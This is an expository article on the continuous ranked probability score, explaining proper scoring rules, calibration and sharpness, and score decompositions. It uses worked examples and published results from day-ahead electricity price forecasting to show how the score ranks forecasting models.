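# The continuous ranked probability score and how adding it up across hours affects the comparison of forecasts

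## Distributional forecasts and how they are graded

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a forecast of a quantity, such as a temperature, a river's flow or the price of electricity, once the outcome is known. It applies to forecasts that give probabilities for all the values the quantity might take instead of a single best guess. The score has the same unit as the quantity, and lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls it the most popular score for such forecasts in meteorology. It is also the standard score in research on electricity prices.

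Quantities like these often come in sets, one value for each hour of the day. A forecaster who predicts a day's 24 electricity prices gets 24 scores. They can add up the scores, look at them hour by hour, or instead forecast and score the total of the day's prices. The choice can change which of two forecasting models looks better.

### The day-ahead auction

Europe's largest short-term electricity market is the day-ahead auction, which takes place at noon on the day before delivery. Buyers and sellers submit bids for the whole of the next day, and a single calculation sets all of that day's prices. On one of the exchanges involved, results typically appear at 12:45 or later, according to Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market*. The auction produced 24 hourly prices until September 2025 and has since produced 96, one per quarter-hour (Hirth 2026, *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price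 volatility?*). Forecasting research still mostly uses hourly prices, and the auction in Great Britain is still hourly.

Storing electricity is so expensive that the price in each hour depends almost entirely on supply and demand in that hour. Solar power pushes prices down around midday, and a few hours later, during the evening peak, they can be several times higher. Prices sometimes fall below zero, which would not happen if producers could cheaply store their output and sell it later. Hirth calculates that the standard deviation of hourly prices in Germany, excluding the most extreme prices, was 50–51% of the yearly average price in 2024–2026, compared with 24–40% in the 2010s.

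Some hours are also harder to forecast than others. Kloster and Benth (2026), in *The fine structure of electricity price volatility*, estimated the size of day-to-day price shocks for each delivery hour in Germany, Norway and Spain, after removing the predictable drift of prices back towards their usual level. In all three markets the shocks are small in the early hours, grow through the day, peak around 18:00–19:00 and ease slightly afterwards. Early-hour prices are also easier to predict from the previous day's prices. One explanation Kloster and Benth raise is that the auction sets the prices for all hours at once, so the last hour's price is fixed almost a day further ahead of delivery than the first hour's.

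The symbol $p_{d,h}$ denotes the price on day $d$ in hour $h$, where $h$ runs from 1 to 24 and hour 19 is the hour from 18:00 to 19:00. On the morning of day $d-1$, a forecaster knows all 24 prices for day $d-1$, because the auction set them the day before, but none of the prices for day $d$. The forecasts for all 24 hours of day $d$ therefore rest on the same information. Because of clock changes, one day in spring has 23 hours and one in autumn has 25. Some researchers fill in the missing spring hour, while *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of the British auction, keeps the spring day at 23 hours.

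### Point forecasts and predictive distributions

A point forecast is a single number, such as a price of 85 euros per megawatt-hour for hour 19 tomorrow. It doesn't show how far off the forecaster expects to be. A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible prices, and forecasters can present it in three forms.

A forecast for hour 19 might consist of five equally likely prices: 60, 75, 85, 100 and 140 euros. A finite set of possible outcomes like this is called an ensemble, and each price is a member. The same forecast can be written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(x)$, which gives the probability that the price will be at most $x$. Three of the five members are 85 or lower, so $F(85) = 0.6$. The forecast can also be written as a list of quantiles, each of which is the lowest price at which the CDF reaches a given probability.

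| Price (€/MWh) | 60 | 75 | 85 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble: probability of this member | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CDF: $F(x)$ from this price up to the next | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Quantiles: this price is the quantile at level | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The CDF jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at 85 euros, so 85 euros is the quantile for every level between 40% and 60%, including the median (the 50% quantile). The average of the five members is higher, at 92 euros, because the one very high price pulls it up. Either number could serve as a point forecast from this distribution, although they differ by 7 euros.

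All three forms are in use. In the British study, each model produces eleven quantiles for every delivery hour, at levels from 5% to 95%. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares large general-purpose models with two models built for electricity prices. Amazon's Chronos-2 gives 21 quantiles, while TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, spreads probability over a fixed set of price bins. One of the specialised models is a neural network that returns four parameters of a mathematical curve, which determine the whole distribution. Two other models give only a point forecast, so Lipiecki and Weron built a distribution from each model's errors over the previous year.

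Ensembles come mainly from weather forecasting. A weather service runs its simulation of the atmosphere several times from slightly different estimates of the current state and treats the results as a sample from the predictive distribution.

The CDF is the most general of the three. Some distributions have no density, the smooth curve that shows how concentrated probability is around each value. A rainfall forecast, for instance, gives a positive probability to exactly zero, and an ensemble puts all its probability on a finite set of values. Every distribution has a CDF, which is one reason a score that uses it has been so practical.

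### Scoring rules and averages

A scoring rule assigns a number $S(F, y)$ to a predictive distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$. Most recent work treats this number as a penalty, so smaller is better. Older work often treats it as a reward, which only flips the sign.

Suppose the price in hour 19 turns out to be 130 euros. The forecast in the table gave a one-in-five chance of a price above 100 euros, so this outcome does not make it a bad forecast. A rival forecast that gave a 1% chance would look worse, but a single evening does not refute it either, because an outcome is compatible with almost any distribution that gives it some probability.

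Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. Errors in the probabilities show up only over many cases. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster had put it below 20%. The forecaster could evidently tell wetter days from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

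Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who forecasts the historical distribution of hour-19 prices every evening may be well calibrated but offer little help in planning for tomorrow. A useful forecast is also sharp, meaning that its distributions are concentrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. A good scoring rule has to assess the two together.

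The usual comparison of two models therefore scores each of them on the same $n$ cases and takes the average:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(F_i, y_i)$$

The model with the lower average score is judged better. A year of hourly prices gives $n = 8{,}760$, which is enough for much of the day-to-day luck to average out, though luck is substantially correlated across the 24 hours of a day.

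### Proper scoring rules

Averaging helps only if the scoring rule is sound, and some natural-looking rules are not. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An honest report scores 0.7 when it rains and 0.3 when it does not, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A report of 100% scores 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not, for an average of 0.70, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain of rain than by reporting honestly.

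Now take the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, as a penalty. If the forecaster's real belief is $q$ and the stated probability is $p$, the expected penalty works out as

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

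A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than his or her true belief. In symbols, with $G$ for the distribution from which the outcome $Y$ really comes and $F$ for any other report,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,[S(G,Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,[S(F,Y)].$$

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F$ and $G$ are the same distribution. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a wrong forecast may do as well as the right one.

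The same fault affects price forecasts. The continuous version of the faulty rule scores a forecast by the density it gives to the observed price. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster whose belief follows a normal distribution can expect a higher score by reporting a narrow, flat distribution around the centre instead. For example, if a forecaster's belief is centred on €85 with a standard deviation of €20, reporting that belief gives an expected score of 0.0141. Reporting that the price will certainly lie between €80 and €90, with every price in that band equally likely, gives 0.0197, about 40% more, even though the forecaster believes there is a four in five chance that the price will fall outside the band.

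Tuning real forecasts with an improper rule can do a lot of damage. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each with a five-member ensemble. The ensembles were too narrow, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars, while the typical error of their average was 3.30. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution and looked for the common factor that, when multiplied by the spread, gave the best average score. Under four proper rules the best factor was between 1.62 (for the CRPS) and 2.41, which made the distributions wider. Under the density rule it was 0.05. Under another improper rule, which rewards the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome, it was 0.02. Tuning the forecasts with either improper rule would have removed nearly all the uncertainty from forecasts that already had too little. Meteorologists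 had used the second one to assess ensembles.

Propriety guarantees only that no forecast will score better than the true distribution in the long run, and no real price model produces that distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. They consider this unavoidable and conclude that the evaluator must choose a rule that suits the forecast's use.

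### From Brier's score to the CRPS

The squared penalty for yes-or-no events goes back to Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried about forecasters "playing the system". In his example of ten rain forecasts the score was 0.19, against 0.42 for stating the overall frequency of rain, 30%, every time. (He added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures.) I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. These rules suited events and categories better than quantities, because their continuous versions gave no credit for probability placed close to the value that occurred. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein published a score for ordered categories that did take closeness into account. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, then gave a general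 method. They applied a yes-or-no score to the forecast probability that the outcome would be at or below a threshold. Because the result depends on the threshold chosen, they added up the scores over all thresholds. With the squared penalty this gives the CRPS. In a footnote they credit a researcher named Brown with reaching an apparently equivalent rule by a different method. Later work usually cites the journal version, Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Few people used the score for years afterwards, partly because it lacked convenient formulas, until meteorologists took it up again around 2000.

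## What the CRPS measures and what it rewards

Matheson and Winkler's rule, with the squared penalty, fits into one formula. For a forecast CDF $F$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ equals 1 when $x$ is at or above the outcome $y$ and 0 when $x$ is below it. As a function of $x$, it is a step at $y$, which is the CDF a forecaster would give if they knew the outcome in advance. At each price $x$, the bracket is the difference between the forecast probability that the price would be at most $x$ and this 0 or 1. The integral adds up the squared differences over all prices.

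### The score as an area

The five-member forecast for hour 19 gave equal probability to 60, 75, 85, 100 and 140 euros, and the actual price was 130. The forecast CDF and the step function at the observed price are both flat between these prices, so the integral is the sum of the areas of five rectangles.

| Price range (€/MWh) | $F(x)$ | Step | Squared gap | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
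| 60–75 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 75–85 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 85–100 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 15 | 5.4 |
| 100–130 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 30 | 19.2 |
| 130–140 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |

The score is 27.2 euros. About 70% of it comes from the stretch between 100 and 130 euros, because the forecast gave an 80% chance that the price would be 100 euros or less. If the price had been 85 euros, the same forecast would have scored 6.2, the lowest score it can get, because the CRPS is smallest when the outcome equals the forecast's median. Only a forecast with all its probability on the outcome scores zero.

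*A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes the score as the area between two CDFs. This picture is helpful, but the formula squares the gap between the CDFs before measuring the area. The plain area in this example is 42 euros, which is also the average distance between the five members and the outcome. The plain area would be an improper score, because a forecaster could expect to do better by misreporting the distribution. Suppose the five-member distribution is the true one. An honest forecaster would then expect a plain area of 29.6, while one who claimed to be certain of 85 euros would expect only 21. With the squared gap, the honest forecaster would expect 14.8 and the one who claimed certainty would still expect 21.

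### Two other forms of the same number

The CRPS also equals the plain area minus the integral of $F(1-F)$ over all prices. Below the outcome the gap is $F$, and squaring it removes $F-F^2=F(1-F)$. Above the outcome the gap is $1-F$, and squaring it removes $(1-F)-(1-F)^2$, which is again $F(1-F)$.

That integral has a simple meaning. Draw two prices $X$ and $X'$ independently from the forecast. The distance between them is the length of the stretch of prices that separates them, and any given price $x$ lies in that stretch with probability $2F(x)(1-F(x))$. The integral is therefore half the average distance between two draws, which gives

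$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

In the example, the score is 42 − 14.8 = 27.2. When the forecast is a single number, the subtracted term is zero and the score is the absolute error. The energy score extends the CRPS to forecasts of several quantities at once by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two lists of numbers.

A forecaster can't get a good score by making the forecast extremely wide. Widening the forecast increases the subtracted term, but it also moves the draws away from the outcome. For a very wide normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average distance to the outcome is about $0.80s$ and the subtracted term is about $0.56s$, so the score still grows with $s$.

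The distance form is convenient for ensembles, but there are two ways to average over pairs of members. The figure of 14.8 counts all 25 ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. That is right if the five prices are the whole forecast. If they are a sample from a larger distribution that is the actual forecast, the self-pairs make the estimated spread too small. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased version that uses only the 20 pairs of different members. It gives 42 − 18.5 = 23.5, so two programs can report different scores for the same five prices. Neither program needs to go through every pair, because *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) gives a formula that only requires sorting the members.

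The third form uses quantiles. If $q$ is a forecast of the quantile at level $\alpha$, its pinball loss is

$$\rho_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

A price 10 euros above the 90% quantile costs 9 euros, and a price 10 euros below it costs 1. To get from the area to this loss, cut the area into horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. Below the outcome, the squared gap $F(x)^2$ is the integral of $2\alpha$ over all levels from 0 to $F(x)$. Each level $\alpha$ then contributes at every price between its quantile $Q(\alpha)$ and the outcome, a stretch of length $y-Q(\alpha)$. That makes $2\alpha(y-Q(\alpha))$, twice the pinball loss. The same step above the outcome gives $2(1-\alpha)(Q(\alpha)-y)$, and so

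$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\alpha\bigl(Q(\alpha),y\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

| Levels | Quantile (€/MWh) | Distance to 130 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 60 | 70 | 2.8 |
| 20–40% | 75 | 55 | 6.6 |
| 40–60% | 85 | 45 | 9.0 |
| 60–80% | 100 | 30 | 8.4 |
| 80–100% | 140 | 10 | 0.4 |

The total is again 27.2. The factor of 2 is easy to leave out. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), which is about financial portfolios, includes it, but Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) omit it from the corresponding formula in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*.

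### Why the true distribution scores best

The proof that the CRPS is strictly proper needs only the yes-or-no penalty. Fix a price $x$ and consider the event that the outcome is at most $x$. Its true probability is $G(x)$ and the forecast gives it $F(x)$. The expected squared penalty is then $(F(x)-G(x))^2+G(x)(1-G(x))$, as in the rain example. Adding this up over all prices gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int(F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx+\int G(x)(1-G(x))\,dx.$$

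The forecaster cannot affect the second integral. The first is never negative and is zero only when $F$ and $G$ are the same distribution, so reporting any distribution other than $G$ gives a higher expected score.

The second integral is the expected score of a perfect forecast. It equals half the average distance between two draws from the true distribution, so it is positive whenever the outcome is uncertain. A good forecast for a volatile evening hour can therefore have a higher CRPS than a poor forecast for a quiet night hour.

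Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS is strictly proper only if the distributions have a finite mean. Without that condition it is still proper, but some distributions have such heavy tails that the second integral is infinite. Every report then has an infinite expected score, so the expected score cannot be used to compare reports. A quantity with fixed upper and lower limits always has a finite mean.

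### What a wrong spread or a bias costs

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the integral has an exact solution. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, $\Phi$ for the standard normal CDF and $\varphi$ for its density,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\}.$$

If a forecast for one evening is centred on 85 euros with a standard deviation of 20, and the price turns out to be 130, then $z=2.25$, $\Phi(z)=0.9878$ and $\varphi(z)=0.0317$. The bracket comes to 2.195 + 0.063 − 0.564 = 1.694, and the score is 33.9 euros. A forecast with the same centre and twice the spread scores 27.7, so it does better that evening. On an evening when the price is exactly 85 euros, the wider forecast scores 9.3 and the narrower one 4.7.

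Which forecast does better in the long run depends on the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gap between a draw from an unbiased forecast and the outcome is then also normal, with variance $1+\sigma^2$, and the distance form gives an expected score of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

At $\sigma=1$ this is $1/\sqrt{\pi}=0.564$. The table also shows the logarithmic score for the same errors, which is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome.

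| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Increase in CRPS | Increase in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.564 | – | – |
| Half the true spread | 0.610 | 8.1% | 0.81 |
| Twice the true spread | 0.656 | 16.2% | 0.32 |
| Right spread, mean off by one standard deviation | 0.835 | 48.0% | 0.50 |

A forecast with twice the true spread has exactly twice the penalty of one with half the true spread. The penalty here is the extra expected CRPS, $\int(F-G)^2dx$, which stays the same if the forecast and the truth trade places and grows in proportion to the scale of prices. Because of the symmetry, forecasting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 has the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. Because of the scaling, that penalty is twice the penalty for forecasting 1/2 when the truth is 1. The same argument works for any factor, so a forecast that is three times too wide has three times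 the penalty of one that is three times too narrow.

The logarithmic score reverses this order, penalizing a halved spread about two and a half times as much as a doubled one. If a forecaster can't avoid getting the spread wrong, the CRPS gives a smaller penalty for making it too narrow, while the logarithmic score gives a smaller penalty for making it too wide.

Small errors in the spread raise the expected CRPS very little. A forecast that is 10% too wide scores 0.24% above the best possible value, and one that is 20% too narrow scores 1.1% above it. A bias of half a standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 12%.

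When ECMWF tested a new version of its forecasting system, the CRPS for tropical temperatures at a pressure of 250 hPa, roughly 10 kilometres up, got worse by several percent. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden approximated the errors with a normal distribution and attributed 86% of the change to bias, 14% to larger errors of the ensemble average, and less than 0.1% to spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees, but the change had a large effect because the bias was already about as large as the standard deviation of the errors.

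Leutbecher and Haiden also point out that if a forecast has a bias that nobody removes, tuning its spread to minimise the CRPS makes it too wide. With a bias of one standard deviation in the normal example, the best spread is about 1.48 times the true one, and using it lowers the expected score from 0.835 to 0.808. The wider spread is sensible for someone who uses the forecast as it comes, but a user who later corrects the bias gets a forecast that is much too wide. Leutbecher and Haiden therefore recommend also looking at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts.

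### Near misses and extreme outcomes

The CRPS gives credit for probability placed close to the outcome, while the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome. For the earlier forecast that spreads all its probability evenly between 80 and 90 euros, the CRPS is 4.3 if the price is 91 euros and 43.3 if it is 130 euros. The logarithmic score is infinite in both cases.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a disagreement over whether a score should consider how far a forecast's probability lies from the true value. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability attached to a small interval around the true value should count. Some atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that take distance into account, which Gneiting and Raftery find especially desirable when a forecast has several separate peaks. Because the CRPS takes distance into account, it also depends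 on how the forecast spread its probability over values that did not occur.

The two scores also differ in which outcome gives a forecast its best (lowest) score. Jordan and colleagues plot both for a skewed forecast of a quantity that cannot be negative. The logarithmic score is lowest when the outcome is the most likely value and rises steeply as the outcome approaches zero, while the CRPS is lowest at the median and rises more gently.

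For outcomes far from the centre of the forecast, the CRPS grows linearly with the distance, while the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the distance. If the forecast is standard normal and the outcome is 5 standard deviations out, the CRPS is 4.44 and the logarithmic score is 13.4. At 10 standard deviations, they are 9.44 and 50.9.

The CRPS gives little weight to the tails, so someone who worries about price spikes has reason to distrust it here. In the quantile form, the levels below 5% and above 95% together supply only 2% of the expected score for a correct normal forecast, and those below 1% and above 99% supply 0.1%. The middle half of the levels supplies 66%. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of electricity demand, reports that a refined model improved the CRPS by only 1.2%, while its loss at the 1% quantile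 fell by 14%. A grid operator who holds reserves against extreme demand would care about the improvement at the 1% quantile.

The average logarithmic score becomes infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to even one outcome that occurred, however good the other forecasts were. This happened to one of the solar-flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). An infinite score may be fair to a forecaster who ruled out something that then happened, but it makes the average useless for comparing how good the rest of the forecasts were. The logarithmic score also needs a density, which an ensemble lacks. Software can estimate one from a simulated sample, but Jordan and colleagues warn that the score can then depend heavily on a smoothing setting when the outcome falls in the tail.

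Switching scores would not fully solve the problem of tails either. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a result that holds for proper scoring rules under weak conditions: for any true distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, describes a more modest remedy, which is to give some prices more weight in the integral. Counting only prices above 100 euros, for instance, is equivalent to raising every lower price to 100 in both the forecast and the outcome, then computing the ordinary CRPS. In the five-member example, this gives 19.6. The weighted score remains proper, but the evaluator has to choose the threshold.

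### Sharpness subject to calibration

A proper score assesses calibration and sharpness together. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated in the strong sense that, whenever they issue a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The first integral in the propriety formula is then zero, leaving half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, which is a measure of spread. Among forecasters calibrated in this sense, the CRPS therefore ranks only by sharpness, with the sharpest first.

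*A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) discusses the general result that a calibrated forecast with more information is, on average, at least as sharp as one with less. For example, knowing tomorrow's expected wind output lets a forecaster narrow the price range and remain calibrated. Narrowing it without that information would make the forecast overconfident.

Simple checks of calibration do not establish it in the strong sense above. A common check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast's intervals. The 90% intervals should contain 90% of the outcomes, but they can do so while being too wide on some days and too narrow on others.

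Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changes from step to step and compared three ways of building 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each. They evaluated the intervals with the interval score, which adds the interval's width to a penalty when the outcome falls outside it.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 0.48 |
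| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 0.79 |
| Designed for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 0.52 |

Coverage does not distinguish the three intervals. If we chose the narrowest, we would choose the third, which shrinks to a single point exactly when uncertainty is greatest. The interval from the true distribution has the best interval score.

### Splitting a mean score into parts

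A high average CRPS can result from bias, from a spread that is too wide or too narrow, or from a quantity that is hard to predict. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to split the average into parts with separate meanings.

The idea began with the squared penalty for yes-or-no events, for which Allan Murphy published a decomposition in 1973. It takes three average scores. One belongs to the original forecasts. Another belongs to recalibrated forecasts, which replace each stated probability with the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster stated it. If it rained on half of the days with a stated 80% chance, the recalibrated forecast for those days is 50%. The last belongs to a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Then

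$$\bar S=\underbrace{(\bar S-\bar S_{\text{recal}})}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{(\bar S_{\text{const}}-\bar S_{\text{recal}})}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar S_{\text{const}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the increase in the score from stating the wrong probabilities, and discrimination is the reduction from telling different situations apart. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. A forecaster who always states the overall frequency has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination.

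The recalibration step is difficult for the CRPS because a whole distribution is harder to recalibrate than one probability. Hersbach (2000) found a method for ensembles that compares, for each gap between neighbouring members, the probability the ensemble places below the gap with how often the outcome fell below it. With five members, for example, the outcome should fall below the gap between the second and third members 40% of the time. The squared differences, each weighted by the average width of its gap, add up to the miscalibration part. Hersbach then defined discrimination as the remainder. Arnold and colleagues point out that this remainder can be negative, which makes no sense for a gain from telling situations apart.

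Candille and Talagrand (2005) followed Murphy's method more closely and grouped the occasions on which the forecaster issued the same distribution. In practice no two distributions are exactly alike, so each group contains one day, the recalibrated forecast is that day's outcome, and its score is zero. Their method therefore attributes the entire score to miscalibration. Other researchers split the squared penalty at every threshold, or the pinball loss at every quantile level, and added up the results. This works, but it evaluates individual probabilities or quantiles instead of whole distributions.

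Arnold and colleagues propose recalibrating forecasts so that if one distribution lies higher than another, its recalibrated version does not lie lower. This keeps all three parts from being negative and avoids the one-day groups. The method needs enough pairs of forecasts in which one clearly lies higher than the other, which excludes pairs whose CDFs cross.

The choice of method affects the answer. For one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport from a 52-member ensemble, Arnold and colleagues report a mean CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty part of 1.21. The miscalibration part and the discrimination part that follows from it are:

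| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping identical forecasts | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Quantile by quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Threshold by threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach's method, slightly modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Miscalibration accounts for between 11% and 24% of the score, depending on which of the three usable methods is applied. By all three, the forecasts discriminate well and miscalibration is the smaller part of the score, but a claim such as "a tenth of the score is miscalibration" is hard to interpret without the name of the method.

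The CRPS of two pooled samples is the weighted average of their separate scores, but the components of its decomposition don't average this way (Leutbecher, 2016, *Ensemble Verification II*, a training course). The miscalibration of a year of hourly forecasts is therefore not the average of the miscalibrations for each of the 24 hours of the day.

### Coverage and CRPS in German price forecasts

In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) report both the CRPS and a coverage check for each model. They forecast German day-ahead prices with neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution for each of the 24 hours. One version uses the normal distribution, and the other uses Johnson's SU, a four-parameter distribution that can be skewed and heavy-tailed. They retrained the networks every day and tested them on 554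 days ending in December 2020.

The simplest competitor is a naive forecast. It uses the previous day's price for Tuesday to Friday and the price from a week earlier for the other days, then adds randomly chosen past errors to build a distribution. Two other competitors use quantile regression to turn point forecasts into distributions.

Marcjasz and colleagues trained each kind of network four times and pooled the four forecasts in two ways: by averaging the probabilities that the four CDFs give at each price, and by averaging the four prices at each quantile level. Suppose two normal forecasts have centres at 80 and 100 euros and standard deviations of 10. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with a standard deviation of about 14, which covers both centres, while averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on 90 with a standard deviation of 10.

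They tested coverage by applying Kupiec's test to each hour separately. An hour passes for the 50% interval if the price fell inside it on roughly 46–54% of the 554 days, and for the 90% interval if it did so on about 87.5–92.5%. The scores are half-scale CRPS values, computed as the average pinball loss over 99 quantiles. The halving doesn't affect the ranking.

| Model | Half-scale CRPS (€/MWh) | Hours passing, 50% interval | Hours passing, 90% interval |
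|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| Linear regression with quantile regression | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Point-forecast network with quantile regression | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Normal networks, averaged probabilities | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal networks, averaged quantiles | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU networks, averaged probabilities | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson's SU networks, averaged quantiles | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

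The naive forecast has by far the worst CRPS and the best coverage. Its typical error is 9.34 euros, against 3.56 for the best model in the table, but its distribution is built from its own past errors and is about as wide as it needs to be. A trader who chose a model by coverage alone would choose the least useful one.

The two ways of pooling the Johnson's SU networks have scores that differ by 0.4%, yet one passes the 50% test in 14 hours and the other in a single hour. The normal example suggests why. A forecast that is 10% too wide has a 50% interval that contains the outcome 54% of the time, which is about where Kupiec's test starts to reject it with 554 days of data. But its expected CRPS is only 0.24% above the best possible. Averaging probabilities tends to widen a forecast, so excess width is the likely cause, though the pass counts alone don't show whether the intervals were too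 wide or too narrow.

A small difference in CRPS can be statistically significant. Marcjasz and colleagues tested whether the gaps in daily scores could be due to chance, and the Johnson's SU networks with averaged quantiles were significantly better than every other model. The pool with the better coverage also had the better CRPS, but by a small margin.

### Does the CRPS punish miscalibration too weakly?

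Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer argue in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (June 2026) that proper scoring rules often favour sharpness at the expense of calibration and leave models overconfident. They cite earlier work in which models trained with the pinball loss or the logarithmic score were miscalibrated, and they call for training objectives that aim at calibration directly.

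They tested one such objective on hourly European prices. A neural network made a set of point forecasts for the next 24 hours, and a further step turned these into quantiles. They trained that step once with the ordinary pinball loss and once with a loss that weights sharpness and correct coverage equally. They also trained a normalizing flow, a different type of model, with three proper scores. Calibration error here is the gap between the stated quantile levels and the observed frequencies, so lower is better.

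| Model | Training loss | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with quantile step | Pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Network with quantile step | Calibration-oriented loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Normalizing flow | Logarithmic score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalizing flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalizing flow | Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

These results do not support the proposed remedy. The calibration-oriented loss made the CRPS worse and more than doubled the calibration error. Among the flows, the one trained with the CRPS was the best calibrated. The loss was not the only difference, because the pinball version used a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile, while the calibration-oriented version used a small neural network. Lettner and colleagues suggest that this difference may have contributed, along with the way electricity prices depend on their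 own past. Still, a proper score did not lead to worse calibration than the alternative in any of the results.

Under a strictly proper score, a miscalibrated forecast always has a worse expected score than the same forecast after correct recalibration, so the score does not reward overconfidence. The overconfidence must have another cause. A flexible model can fit past prices too closely, so that its narrow distributions look accurate on the training data but fail on new days. The market may also change between training and use. Both problems can affect a loss that checks coverage on the training data too. The usual remedy is to choose models by their scores on unseen data, and the CRPS works well for that.

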